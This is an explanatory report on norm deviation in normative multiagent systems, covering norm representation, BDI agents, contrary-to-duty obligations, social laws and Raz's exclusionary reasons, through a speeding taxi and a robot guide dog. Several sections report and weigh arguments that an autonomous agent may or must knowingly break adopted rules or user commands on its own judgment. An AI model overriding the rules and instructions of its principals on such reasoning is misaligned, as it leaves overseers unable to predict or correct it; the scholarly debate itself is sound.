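# When an Agent Should Not Apply a Norm It Has Adopted: Norm Deviation in Normative Multiagent Systems

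## What it means to adopt a norm and then not apply it

A multiagent system is a group of software agents, often including people or robots, in which each agent pursues its own goals in a shared environment. Examples include an online marketplace with automated buyers and sellers, and city traffic with driverless cars. Because the agents interfere with one another, designers often add norms, which are rules that make something obligatory, forbidden or permitted for certain agents in certain conditions. A speed limit is a norm, and so is the rule that a buyer pays for what arrives. Researchers call a system with norms a normative multiagent system. Their field developed at the intersection of computer science, sociology and legal philosophy, and it takes much of its formalism from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

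*Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) proposes a definition of such systems in which agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms", and the normative systems specify how, and how far, the agents can change those norms. The definition therefore includes the choice to break a norm. Norms on this view are soft constraints. Some agents will not keep them, and the system has to be ready for that, for instance by monitoring behaviour and punishing violations or rewarding good conduct.

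A designer can also remove the choice of whether to comply by building the system so that nobody can break the norm, which is called regimentation. To keep people without tickets off a train, for example, a railway can put up a fence whose gate opens only for a valid ticket, instead of posting a rule and sending inspectors. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) uses the train example to show the limits of regimentation. The method works for some prohibitions but poorly for obligations, because no barrier can make an autonomous agent perform an act it has decided against. For obligations, the designer has to use incentives and deterrents instead. Regimentation can fail even for prohibitions, since a determined traveller can break a ticket barrier.

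An agent deviates from a norm when it has accepted the norm as a guide to its own decisions, knows that the norm applies now, could comply, and does something else. This less familiar case lies between the agent that cannot break a rule and the agent that does not care about rules. Deviation is narrower than violation, which covers any behaviour contrary to an applicable norm, whether the agent intended it or not. Whether deviation can ever be right, and how software could tell, are hard questions, and they get harder if deviation is confused with other behaviour that looks the same to an observer.

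### What a norm contains

According to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, a complete prescription indicates who is to do what, in which circumstances, and whether the act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Andrighetto and colleagues adopt his classification. Software needs the same information in a form it can process. *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, gives a norm seven components: its goals, its addressees, the agents who benefit, the context in which it holds, a set of exception states, rewards and punishments. The first two and the context may never be empty, since a norm without goals would require nothing, one without addressees would bind nobody, and one without a context would apply either never or always. Rewards and punishments are optional, and other agents are responsible for delivering them.

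Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013), in *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, write a norm as a tuple ⟨D, C, A, E, S, R⟩. D is the modality (obligation, prohibition or permission), C the behaviour in question, A the condition that activates the norm, E the condition under which it expires, S the sanction and R the reward. Their running example is a software assistant that plans driving routes, and one of its traffic norms looks like this:

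⟨O, slow(Area), heavyRain(Area), ¬heavyRain(Area), fine(Area), –⟩

Drivers must slow down in an area once heavy rain starts there, the duty ends when the rain stops, and a driver who ignores it risks a fine. The tuple does not specify an addressee; the norm binds every agent under its influence. For most purposes it is enough to identify a norm's addressee, condition, requirement and sanction. For an urban speed limit, the addressee is any driver, human or software; the condition is being on a road inside the zone; the requirement is to drive at 50 km/h or less; and the sanction is a fine.

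The norm is general and conditional, but an agent's obligation at a given moment is neither. When rain starts in area a1, the assistant substitutes a1 for the norm's variable and obtains what Criado and colleagues call an instance, an unconditional statement that binds this agent to slow(a1). This step is called detachment. An agent that deviates departs from an instance but still holds the norm, which will produce another instance the next time it rains.

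### From the norm to the act

To follow a norm, an agent has to recognise it, accept it, find that it applies, decide to comply, and then act on that decision.

Recognition means learning that the norm is in force. A designer may have built the norm in, or an authority may announce it while the system is running. Announcements matter most in open systems. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues note that agents in these systems enter and leave social settings whose norms the agents' designers did not know.

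The agent then decides whether to accept the norm. López y López and colleagues set four conditions for adoption: the agent recognises itself as an addressee, it has not already adopted the norm, a recognised authority issued the norm, and the agent has reasons to stay in the society to which the norm belongs. The last condition is what makes adoption an autonomous decision. An agent meets it if it can still achieve its important goals despite the duties of membership, so it can adopt a whole body of norms while knowing that some of them will hinder it.

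The agent then has to judge whether an adopted norm applies in the current situation, which can be a matter of degree. If a weather server reports a 75 per cent chance of heavy rain in a1, the assistant that Criado and colleagues describe gives the norm instance a relevance of 0.75. The agent then decides whether to comply, and acts only after that decision.

Much of the work on these stages starts from the BDI agent, which uses beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (what it would like to bring about) and intentions (what it has decided to do) to select plans for reaching its goals. Criado and colleagues add a set of norms and a set of instances to these. On each cycle, their agent updates its beliefs, norms and instances from what it perceives. It then decides which instances to obey and turns each decision into a new desire. Finally, it picks a plan based on all its desires.

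Deviation belongs to the fourth stage. The framework of López y López and colleagues shows this by keeping three sets of norms for each agent: those it has adopted, those it intends to comply with, and those it rejects. The intended and rejected norms are both subsets of the adopted ones, so a "rejected" norm is one the agent still holds but declines to act on in the present state of the world, not one it never accepted or has thrown out. An architecture can represent deviation only if it allows this combination.

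The border with the fifth stage is less clear. In the model of Criado and colleagues, a decision to obey produces only a desire, which still has to compete with others when the agent chooses a plan. An agent can decide to keep the speed limit and still choose a plan that breaks it. If it knew what the plan involved, it has deviated, even though it made the decision in two steps. In the same model, an agent can also ignore an instance of a norm, rather than obey or deliberately violate it, when its willingness to comply is close enough to zero in either direction. Ignoring a known instance is also deviation if the agent then fails to perform the required act, though there is less of a decision to examine afterwards.

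What it means not to apply a norm also depends on what the norm was supposed to do. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, objects to treating norms only as devices for restricting an agent's options. Norms also give people goals that they did not have before. An agent that does not apply a prohibition keeps an option that the norm would have removed, while an agent that does not apply an obligation fails to take up a goal. The second case is harder to spot because the required action may never have been among the options the agent was considering.

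### A taxi in a 50 km/h zone

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example used throughout this report. A driverless taxi exceeds a 50 km/h speed limit because its passenger is in a medical emergency and needs to reach the destination sooner. It expects the authorities to void the fine because it had good cause. The paper compares this taxi with another that speeds on an empty, dry road with good visibility, simply to arrive earlier. A speed camera could record both violations identically, even though the taxis had different reasons for speeding.

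The first taxi is a case of deviation only if some details that the story leaves open are filled in. Suppose that the taxi has adopted the limit and keeps to it on ordinary journeys, that it knows where the zone begins, that its brakes work, and that it has no special legal status, but that it drives at 70 this time. Changing just one of these details can turn the case into something other than deviation.

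If the taxi speeds because road workers put up the sign this morning and its map is a day old, it violates the norm without deviating from it. It did not recognize that the norm applied, so it made no decision about it. Slavkovik and colleagues treat such violations as unintentional and as a symptom of poor transparency about which norms are in force and for whom. Ignorance need not remove liability, however. Andrighetto and colleagues point out that someone who knows a rule knows that others can hold them to account for breaking it, but that this does not mean only those who know the rule are accountable. Still, an agent that does not know about a norm has done no reasoning about it that could be assessed. Even if a passenger in distress gave the taxi an excellent reason to speed, the taxi did not weigh that reason against the limit.

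Suppose instead that the taxi knows the limit, decides to keep it, and has a brake failure on a hill. This is inability, and the process fails at the last stage. The taxi can offer what Slavkovik and colleagues call an excuse, an argument that compliance was out of the agent's control. The taxi with the sick passenger needs a justification, a reason why it should not suffer the sanction although it could have complied. An agent would probably offer whichever account has milder consequences for it, and that is usually the excuse. Designers should therefore be wary of a taxi that reports an emergency as though it had no alternative to speeding, when it could have driven at 50 and arrived later.

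The case is simpler when a norm's condition does not hold. If the limit applies only during school hours, the taxi does not violate it by driving at 70 at two in the morning. The only difficulty is telling when a norm stops applying. In the scheme of Criado and colleagues, an instance of a norm stays active until its expiry condition is met, even if the condition that activated it no longer holds. The rain norm expires when the rain ends, which is also when its activating condition stops holding. But a duty that arises on entering a zone might last until the vehicle passes an end sign. An agent that checks only whether the activating condition still holds will sometimes wrongly conclude that the norm no longer applies.

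Exceptions cause more confusion. Suppose the traffic code exempts any vehicle carrying a passenger in a medical emergency. The taxi that drives at 70 is then applying the code, exemption included, and needs no judgement beyond recognising the emergency. The exemption may be part of the norm or a separate permission, but either way the taxi has no obligation to drive at 50. Criado and colleagues treat permissions in general as exceptions to broader obligations and prohibitions. For representing legal rules, Andrighetto and colleagues include the requirement that a formal model keep a general rule and its separately stated exceptions apart, as the statute does, so that people can check the model against the statute.

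The literature is inconsistent about whether an exception removes the duty to comply or only the penalty for not complying. López y López and colleagues introduce exception states as situations in which nobody may punish an addressee for not complying, which suggests that the duty remains. But their formal definitions also bar an agent from intending to comply with a norm while it believes it is in an exception state, which suggests that there is no duty. Slavkovik and colleagues classify the original taxi case as a "norm exception", one of their four types of disobedience. In the procedure they design for institutions, the obligation detaches, the taxi breaches it, and the institution then waives the sanction without altering the norm. Yet their table of what each type of agent expects lists this type as "no detachment", as though the obligation had never arisen. It is better to distinguish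 exceptions from waivers. If an exception is written into the norm, there is nothing to deviate from. A waiver means that the agent deviated and that others accepted its reasons, which they could have refused to do.

The two can still be hard to tell apart in practice, because norms need interpreting. If the code exempts "ambulances", someone has to decide whether a taxi carrying a patient counts as one, and an agent that wants to speed has an interest in deciding that it does.

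Conflict between norms raises a similar problem. Suppose a second norm obliges any carrier to take a passenger whose life is in danger to a hospital by the fastest safe means, and the taxi cannot comply at 50 km/h. Andrighetto and colleagues set out the principles that legal systems use to resolve such conflicts: the more specific rule takes priority over the general one, the rule from the higher authority over the rule from the lower, and the later rule over the earlier. If one of these principles gives the hospital norm priority, the taxi that speeds is doing what the normative system as a whole requires. Slavkovik and colleagues define detachment so that it takes place only after the system has resolved any conflicts, and the overridden norm therefore yields no obligation. They also report an older classification in which priority among conflicting norms counts as a kind of excuse, and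 an excuse presupposes a violation. Their own definition is cleaner, but it works only where the ranking comes from the normative system. If the system has no rule that ranks the two norms, or if the taxi's manufacturer has supplied its own ranking, both obligations stand, and the taxi deviates from whichever one it fails to meet.

Some agent designs hide this difference by allowing a norm to be overridden only by another norm or a competing goal. Criado and colleagues therefore separate proposals in which conflict is the only cause of violation from those in which an agent can deliberately break a norm that conflicts with none of its other mental attitudes.

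Finally, the taxi might have abandoned the norm. After the emergency, its operator deletes the speed limit from the car's norms, and from then on it drives at whatever speed suits the schedule. Each later trip at 70 violates the law but is not a deviation, because the taxi no longer holds the norm. Slavkovik and colleagues give a similar example of a car that always drives above the limit, whatever the limit is, because its owner wants the world to know that he can afford the fines. The deviating taxi, by contrast, drives home at 50 after dropping its passenger at the hospital. A single journey is thus poor evidence, and an observer has to watch the next one to distinguish deviation from abandonment.

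An agent's abandonment of a norm differs from repeal by the legislator, which removes the norm for everyone. Andrighetto and colleagues explain that lawyers distinguish two forms of repeal. Abrogation ends a norm for future events but leaves it in force for past ones, so speeding before the repeal is still a violation. Annulment removes the norm as if the legislator had never enacted it, so earlier deviations no longer count as violations.

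### What an agent ought to do after breaking a norm

An agent that deviates does not step outside the reach of norms. Some obligations exist precisely for those who have broken another one, and logicians call them contrary-to-duty obligations. Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues (2023), in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, count reasoning about them among the benchmark challenges for deontic logic. The best-known example comes from a short paper by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963). It consists of four statements:

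1. A certain man ought to go to the assistance of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These statements look consistent, and none appears to follow from the others. The difficulty arises in standard deontic logic, where "it ought to be that p", written O(p), means roughly that p is true in every ideal world. If g stands for "he goes" and t for "he tells them", the statements become O(g), O(g → t), ¬g → O(¬t) and ¬g. By the first two, he goes in every ideal world and tells them in every ideal world where he goes, so he tells them in every ideal world, which gives O(t). But the last two give O(¬t), because he does not go. He therefore both ought to tell them and ought not to, which is a contradiction in standard deontic logic.

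One can try to avoid the problem by rewriting the conditionals. If the second statement becomes g → O(t), it follows from the fact that he does not go, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from O(g), because he goes in every ideal world. But O(¬g → t) follows for the same reason. One could then derive both the advice to keep quiet and the advice to announce a visit that will not happen, so the logic would offer no guidance to the man who has stayed at home.

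The taxi can be in the same position. It ought to keep to 50, and it ought to be that, if it keeps to 50, it leaves its emergency warning signal off. If it exceeds 50, it ought to switch the signal on so that pedestrians can get out of the way. It does exceed 50. Whether or not the decision to speed was right, a taxi that speeds with its signal on behaves better than one that speeds with it off, and a usable theory of norms must be able to express that difference.

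Guido Governatori has questioned whether Chisholm's paradox is really a paradox. In a talk that Ciabattoni and colleagues summarise, he offered a version that is logically equivalent to the original but does not sound consistent in ordinary language. If the puzzle is not a paradox, it tells us less about what a logic must accommodate, but we still need to say what a driver should do once he is already speeding.

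Contrary-to-duty obligations in this strict sense bind the agent that broke the first norm, but a violation can also bring into force norms that address other agents. López y López and colleagues use the term "interlocking norms" for the general pattern, in which failure to satisfy a primary norm is part of the context of a secondary one. For example, if a student does not pay for a room, the hall manager acquires a duty to act. A secondary norm is an enforcement norm when its goals include the punishments attached to the primary norm. Its addressees may also fail to do their duty, which activates a further norm. This chain could continue indefinitely, so whoever writes the norms has to decide where to stop it.

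None of this is available to a system that treats violation as impossible. Boella and colleagues quote John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, who complained in 1993 that designers of computer systems mostly had no way to specify that a behaviour is illegal but possible. Designers therefore ruled such behaviour out, and so could not specify what should happen after it. Suppose an engineer specifies that the taxi's speed in the zone never exceeds 50. The specification then contains no state in which the taxi is speeding. Because the case never arises, "if the taxi exceeds 50, it switches on its warning signal" and "if the taxi exceeds 50, it leaves its warning signal off" are both true. If a faulty sensor or a steep hill causes the real car to reach 60, the specification contains no instructions for what the car should do.

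## May an agent that has adopted a norm deviate from it?

Many designers of multiagent systems deliberately fix norms as constraints before the system runs, so an agent never has to decide whether to deviate. For example, a taxi agent whose specification rules out speeding cannot speed. Other researchers hold that an autonomous agent must be able to break a norm knowingly, and some argue that it occasionally has a duty to do so.

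### No: designers fix the constraints in advance

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992), in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*, gave a general model of such constraints, which they call social laws. A fuller account, *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995), applies the idea to mobile robots. The setting they have in mind is a building with a hundred or so robots, where a different person programs each one. They do not argue against deviation in so many words, because they assume that every agent obeys. But their work supports an argument against it:

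1. When different people program agents that share a space, the agents will get in each other's way.
2. Designers can prevent this by restricting the agents' actions in advance, while leaving each agent a way to reach its goals.
3. The arrangement works only if every agent keeps to the restrictions.
4. So an agent should treat the restrictions as fixed and do its planning inside them.

Shoham and Tennenholtz argue for laws that restrict what robots may do in advance. Without them, two robots on a collision course could appeal to a central controller, or negotiate and each move a little to the right. But the controller would get too many requests to handle, or the robots would have to negotiate at every step. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without negotiating or asking the controller.

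The claim that restrictions can leave everyone's goals within reach is harder to establish, and most of the theory is about it. A social law is a set of constraints, each of which forbids agents to take an action *a* in any state where a condition φ is true. The designer also chooses focal states, which are the states that agents may want to reach, such as the places where a robot might have a job. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions, so the designer must balance the two.

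Their example of robots on an *n* × *n* grid, where two robots collide if they occupy the same point, shows how much this balance matters. If the robots cannot sense one another, a law can prevent collisions by sending them all round one fixed loop that passes through every point. But a robot may then need on the order of *n*² steps to reach a neighbouring point, which is up to about 10,000 on a 100 × 100 grid. A better law works if the robots can detect others one step away and there are few of them (on the order of √*n*). This law lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribes a pattern of movement inside each block. A robot that would need *t* steps on an empty grid can then reach its target in *t* + 2*n* steps, plus a term that becomes negligible compared with *n* as the grid grows. For a target *n*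 steps away, that is about three times as long as the robot would take alone. The robot can still choose its destinations and the order in which it visits them.

Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the number of states grows. They point out that designers need to solve the problem only once, before the system runs. A law might also forbid more than coordination requires, so Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, look for useful laws with as few constraints as possible. These give an agent whose abilities or goals change the most room to adapt without disturbing the others.

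Fewer constraints would not solve the problem of the taxi with the sick passenger. The definition of a useful law guarantees that the taxi can reach the hospital but sets no deadline, so a 50 km/h speed limit passes the test even if the passenger dies on the way. The limit would fail the test and need changing if the designer made "at the hospital with the passenger alive" a focal state, but the designer would have to think of this beforehand.

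Shoham and Tennenholtz concede that they have simply assumed that every agent will keep to the restrictions. They leave for later work what happens if some agents do not, and how vulnerable the society is to rogue agents. Their model cannot be used to answer these questions, because the function that maps a state, an action and a law to the possible next states returns the empty set for a forbidden action. The model therefore contains no outcome of speeding to compare with the outcome of complying. This weakens the argument that nobody should deviate, which depends on such a comparison.

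Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, addresses part of the problem. If a different person designs each agent, he notes, some laws may be irrational to obey, so he looks for laws that no agent has an incentive to break. He considers two agents, each of which judges a strategy by the worst outcome it could lead to. Suppose a law limits agent 1 to the strategies in a set S′ and agent 2 to those in T′. Let U₁(*s*, T′) be the lowest payoff that agent 1 can receive from strategy *s* if agent 2 obeys. Then agent 1 has no incentive to deviate if there is no strategy *s*\* outside S′ for which

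U₁(*s*\*, T′) > max { U₁(*s*, T′) : *s* in S′ }.

The same has to hold for agent 2. For a fully stable law, Tennenholtz also requires that all of an agent's permitted strategies guarantee it the same payoff. Each agent then obeys in pursuit of its own aims, at least while the other obeys too.

Tennenholtz shows that some encounters have no stable law. Even where one exists, its stability depends on the payoffs. Suppose that on an ordinary trip, driving at 50 guarantees the taxi a payoff of 3, while speeding guarantees only 2 because of the possible fine. The taxi then has no incentive to speed. With a dying passenger on board, driving at 50 might guarantee 0 and speeding 1, so deviation becomes rational even though the law is the same.

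A better reason to want agents that cannot deviate is that allowing deviation limits what manufacturers can guarantee and makes liability harder to establish. *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) separates machines that meet an expectation because they cannot violate it from machines that reason about what they ought to do. A toaster that electrocutes its user has malfunctioned, and ordinary product liability applies. The manufacturer of a machine that reasons can no longer promise that certain behaviour will never occur, only that the machine will always take certain considerations into account. If the machine then causes harm, the harm alone does not show that it was defective.

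### Yes: an autonomous agent can break a norm knowingly

The opposing view is about as old as the theory of social laws. Dignum, Morley and colleagues, in *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents*, want agents that know which norms are in force and choose whether to obey them. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that follows a norm, in the full sense, decides to obey it.
2. A component that deletes every option contrary to the norm leaves no such decision.
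3. Agents need to make this decision while the system is running, because norms conflict and circumstances change.
4. An agent that can decide to obey can also decide not to.
5. So designers should build agents that can adopt a norm and knowingly break it.

Their best-known argument in this debate is that norms cannot work as a simple filter that deletes some of an agent's possible goals, because an agent with such a filter would obey whenever it could. They want obedience to be a motivated decision. They reserve the word "norm" for standards without a fixed penalty and call penalised ones "obligations", but the argument covers both. It is relevant to any design that removes options before the agent deliberates, including some uses of Magnus Boman's decision module.

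A defender of filters can answer that a filter only moves the decision earlier. An agent might think hard about whether to adopt a norm and then install a filter to carry out its decision, much as a person hands over the car keys before the first drink. This objection is fair, and Dignum and colleagues do not answer it directly. They say they want agents to decide in each case whether to obey, but they do not show that every agent capable of adopting norms needs to do so. The argument against filters therefore depends mainly on the claim that agents have to decide at run time.

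They argue against hardwiring norms because circumstances may change and make a norm obsolete, and because agents may meet others from systems with different norms. Conflicts between norms are a third reason. An academic may have a norm to attend the weekly seminar and an obligation to make a telephone call at the same hour. A filter that enforced both would delete every option the academic has. If the designer ranked the norms, the filter would delete only the options that violate the higher-ranked one. But Dignum and colleagues point out that such rankings are usually partial. A company may rank duties to a boss above duties to a co-worker without ranking either against duties to a relative. If the designer did not foresee such a case, the agent has to settle it.

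If norms do not filter an agent's options, they have to enter its reasoning in some other way. Dignum and colleagues describe their work as complementary to an earlier design, the deliberative normative agent, which Castelfranchi, Dignum, Jonker and Treur modelled in DESIRE, a framework for building agents out of components. That agent represents norms explicitly, can communicate and adopt them, and uses an adopted norm as a meta-goal, which is a goal about its own reasoning. Norms influence how the agent generates and selects goals, and how it generates and selects plans. In the taxi, the speed limit could give rise to the goal of slowing down before the zone begins, and could lower the priority of arriving by ten o'clock. It could also prompt the taxi to look for routes around the zone, and count against any plan that involves driving through it at 70. Because the norm never settles the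 outcome by itself, the taxi can generate the goal of slowing down and then select a different one. It can therefore hold the norm and decline to act on it, as deviation requires.

Dignum and colleagues do something similar for the BDI agent. When a norm's condition becomes true, their interpreter adds a "deontic event" to the event queue. The agent's obvious plan for responding to such an event is to do what the norm requires, but an unscrupulous agent may also have a plan to evade a burdensome obligation by leaving the country. An option generator lists the sets of plans that the agent could adopt together, and a deliberation step picks one set based on the agent's preferences among norms, obligations and goals.

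In their worked example, an agent called Al has promised one task to his boss, Bob, and another to a co-worker, Chris, and cannot do both. He also has a norm to tell anyone whose task he does not intend to do. This norm depends on what Al intends, so it does not apply until he has decided, and by then it may be too late to warn anyone. Before generating options, the interpreter therefore adds the duties that each choice would create. Al ends up with eight options, ranging from doing Bob's task and informing Chris to doing nothing and telling nobody. The last option stays on the list, so Al has to reject it himself. A socially responsible Al does Bob's task and informs Chris. If Chris is under severe personal stress and a further norm protects colleagues in that position, Al may put Chris first.

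These arguments show that an agent *can* adopt a norm and break it, but not that it *may*. Inferring the second from the first is the weakest part of the case for deviation. A bank clerk is able to embezzle, and employers may even prefer clerks who refrain by choice to clerks who work behind a locked grille, but embezzling is still not allowed. Designers can likewise consistently want an agent that is able to deviate but never does. Showing that an agent should sometimes deviate requires a case in which complying is wrong. Dignum and colleagues mention such a case among their reasons why an agent might not follow a norm. The agent may work out that the norm does not achieve its original intention and makes matters worse. They leave this case outside the scope of their paper.

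### Sometimes it must: when complying defeats the norm

Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, build their whole account on the case that Dignum and colleagues set aside. In their view responsible agents have to respect the applicable norms and also have to deviate from them when following them blindly may lead to worse outcomes. Slavkovik and colleagues agree that acting responsibly sometimes means disobeying, and add that the ability to disobey can itself be a duty of the agent. One of their examples is a robot guide dog that ought to obey its user's commands. The user orders it forward because the pedestrian light is green. The dog detects a car running the red light and moves the other way. The argument behind such cases has four steps:

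1. A norm serves a purpose.
2. Nobody can word a norm to fit every situation, so complying with it will sometimes defeat its purpose.
3. An agent that can foresee this is partly responsible for the harm that its compliance would cause.
4. In such a case, the agent ought to deviate.

The guide dog fits this argument. The dog has to obey so that its user can get about safely, and obeying this command would get the user hit by a car. The taxi fits less well, although Slavkovik and colleagues place both in the same category. They describe the purpose of a speed limit as making roads safer, and a taxi that keeps to 50 with a sick passenger doesn't defeat that purpose. The reason to speed is to protect the passenger's life, a separate value that competes with road safety. Justifying the speeding therefore requires another premise, that a sufficiently important value from outside the norm can outweigh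 the norm's purpose. Many people would accept this premise here, but it is a stronger claim, and it requires the agent to compare values that the norm's author may already have compared, since legislators who set a limit of 50 knew that some passengers would be in a hurry.

An agent that deviates from a norm to serve the norm's purpose has to identify that purpose correctly, and norms often have several. A guide dog's obedience helps keep its user safe, but it also lets the user plan a route and predict what the dog will do. A dog that refused every command it judged less than ideal would protect its user from cars but be useless as a guide. The argument for deviating is safest when compliance would defeat every plausible purpose of the norm, as it would if the dog obeyed a command to step in front of a car.

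Singh and Singh also limit the premise about foreseeable harm, using the legal doctrine of proximate causation. An agent has no obligation to deviate if it cannot predict that following a norm will cause harm, or if the link between the two is too tenuous. This protects an agent that complied in good faith, but it offers less protection against an agent that wrongly predicts harm and deviates. If the dog mistakes a parked car for a moving one, its user waits at the kerb for a minute, whereas if the taxi mistakes a panic attack for a heart attack, it has driven past other people's children at 70. The case for a duty to deviate is therefore stronger where a mistaken deviation would do little harm, but Singh and Singh's condition does not take that harm into account.

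### Better exceptions, a new norm, or a question to a human

One reply to the premise that nobody can word a norm to fit every situation is to write exceptions into the norm. If the speed limit gives bad results in emergencies, whoever wrote it could add an exception for them, and the taxi would not have to deviate from it. This would also keep the guarantees that make constraints attractive.

The reply succeeds in small, controlled settings. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that constraints can cover every situation there, but deny it for anything larger. For example, the traffic law for the robots on the grid works as long as they only have to travel. When Shoham and Tennenholtz consider robots that move at different speeds, they have to add lanes for each speed. They also propose separate areas for assembly, because robots that stop to assemble parts might block the others. Designers who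 control a warehouse can keep up with the new rules each new purpose needs, because they decide what the robots are for, but nobody has that control over a city.

Outside the warehouse, people who write norms resort to broad terms. According to Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, most important norms are too vague and context-dependent to be of much use unless they address someone who can reason about how to apply them. Avoiding such norms would mean drastic regulation, including tight limits on machine learning. An exception for "emergencies" is also vague, so the taxi has to judge what counts as one. The broadest exception, "unless complying would do more harm than good", would turn every justified deviation into compliance, but the taxi would still be making the same judgement, and the authorities might never review it. A breach of the limit stays on record even if they waive the fine, so someone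 can examine the reasons for it. A taxi that applies the exception correctly has no breach to report.

Revising the norm is the right response when it fails repeatedly. Singh and Singh cite work by Dell'Anna and colleagues on the need for norms to change while a system is running. But if legislators raised the limit to 70 for the sake of one patient, every other journey through the zone would become more dangerous. Revision also takes time and authority. An agent that rewrites the norm for itself on the spot has only abandoned it or deviated from it. Revision and deviation are also compatible. Slavkovik and colleagues treat open, protest-driven disobedience as a signal that a norm may need reform, so a system in which no agent ever deviates would lose one source of evidence about which norms to revise.

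The remaining option is to ask a human, which Singh and Singh consider effective and recommend for difficult cases. The advantage is that the agent does not have to rely on its own judgement. The result depends on whom the agent asks. If the taxi asks a traffic controller who has the authority to suspend the speed limit, and the controller agrees, the taxi is no longer deviating when it speeds. If it asks the passenger, who has no such authority, the answer may inform its decision, but the taxi still breaks the limit if it speeds.

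Asking fails when there is no time or when the only person available is the source of the problem. The guide dog has perhaps a second, and the person it could ask has just ordered it into the road without being able to see the car. An agent that always asks also needs a policy for what to do until someone replies, because if it complies in the meantime, the harm may be done before the answer comes. Singh and Singh mention, as an alternative, an "oracle" that learns from experience with users to answer the questions on which a deviation depends. This would be faster than asking a human, but a machine would again be making the judgement.

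These alternatives cover a large share of the cases offered in favour of deviation. Legislators can write an exception for ambulances, and a bank that wants to relax a lending threshold can ask a manager. The remaining cases are situations that the norm's designers did not foresee or could describe only vaguely, and in which the agent has to act before anyone with authority can respond. The guide dog is clearly in such a situation, but the taxi may not be if it has a radio and can reach someone with authority in time.

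### Exclusionary reasons

Even in these remaining cases, one can doubt whether an agent that is ready to deviate from a norm has adopted it at all. This doubt can be based on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). Raz argued that besides ordinary reasons for and against an act, people have exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, a commanding officer orders a soldier, Jeremy, to take and use a tradesman's van. A friend urges Jeremy to disobey and gives good arguments. Jeremy thinks the friend may be right, but he also thinks that a subordinate should not act on his own view of the merits. He treats the order as a reason to leave his friend's arguments out of his decision, not as a reason that outweighs them.

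On Raz's account, mandatory rules work in the same way. A person who has adopted a rule treats it both as a reason to do what it requires and as a reason not to act on some of the considerations against doing so. Slavkovik and colleagues describe an agent that instead weighs all the reasons for and against complying each time a norm applies, and does whatever comes out best. The agent has to decide whether to post images that a social media platform prohibits. It has two reasons to obey, avoiding a ban and helping to preserve general compliance, each with a weight of 2. Its reasons for posting in open protest have a combined weight of 8, so it posts. An agent that had never adopted the platform's rule could reach the same result by the same calculation, since it too would face a ban and could care about general compliance. By Raz's standard, then, the rule itself plays no part in the decision.

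One reply is to give the adopted norm a weight of its own. The "social conformist" that Dignum and colleagues describe ranks norms above obligations, and other agents could rank them above personal goals. They also observe that a standard of starting work at nine is in itself a reason to start at nine. If employees started then only because they took their children to school first, they would come in later during the holidays. If nine is the norm, they still start at nine. Raz would object that this approach counts some reasons twice. The speed limit exists because fast driving is dangerous. If the taxi weighs the danger and then adds the limit as a further reason, it counts the danger twice, because the limit already reflects it. Raz holds that a valid directive replaces the reasons on which it rests.

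The better reply accepts exclusion but limits its scope. Raz allows for this, since Jeremy says he would refuse an order to commit an atrocity but regards the van as an ordinary case. Singh and Singh report a similar view from the legal philosopher John Finnis, who holds that people ought to comply with the law unless they have an overriding moral reason not to. On this view, a taxi that adopts the speed limit would exclude the schedule, the passenger's impatience, and its own opinion that 70 is safe on this stretch of road as reasons to speed, but not an imminent threat to someone's life. Speeding because a passenger is dying is therefore compatible with having adopted the limit, but speeding on an empty road to arrive earlier is not, because the taxi had undertaken to ignore that reason.

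Limited exclusion differs from an exception, which ends the duty. The agent may weigh a reason outside the scope of exclusion against the duty, but the duty may still outweigh that reason. If the passenger's condition is serious but stable and the route passes a school at closing time, the taxi may consider the emergency and still drive at 50.

A more difficult objection is that the agent must examine every reason to find out which ones the norm excludes, so exclusion saves it no work. *The Morality of Freedom* (Raz, 1986) contains a partial answer, which distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones. Finding out that the total of a long column of numbers is wrong by a large amount may require doing the whole sum again. But if exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the mistake is clear at a glance. Raz takes no position on whether clearly mistaken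 directives are binding, but he argues that even if they are not, an authority could still spare people the work of going through the underlying reasons. Similarly, the guide dog can notice that a car is about to hit its user without reconsidering the merits of obedience.

For this to work, the scope must be set either by the agent when it adopts the norm or by the authority that issues it, so that the agent cannot redraw it whenever the norm becomes inconvenient. A designer could build this into Dignum and colleagues' interpreter by adding a step before deliberation that drops the excluded reasons but keeps all the options. Unlike a filter on goals, this step would leave the agent able to disobey. It would also sometimes produce a worse result than a full calculation. For example, on an empty, dry road with good visibility, the taxi would drive at 50 and its passenger would arrive late,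 even if driving at 70 would harm nobody.

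## Decision modules that filter or reorder an agent's options

In the late 1990s Magnus Boman, a computer scientist in Stockholm, proposed using a normative decision module to apply an agent's norms to its options. The agent describes a decision to the module, which recommends an action and never recommends one that breaks a norm. A module could instead keep norm-breaking actions but lower their value, or rank them below every compliant action. These designs can give the same taxi different advice, and they differ in who decides whether to deviate.

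### What the agent sends and what it gets back

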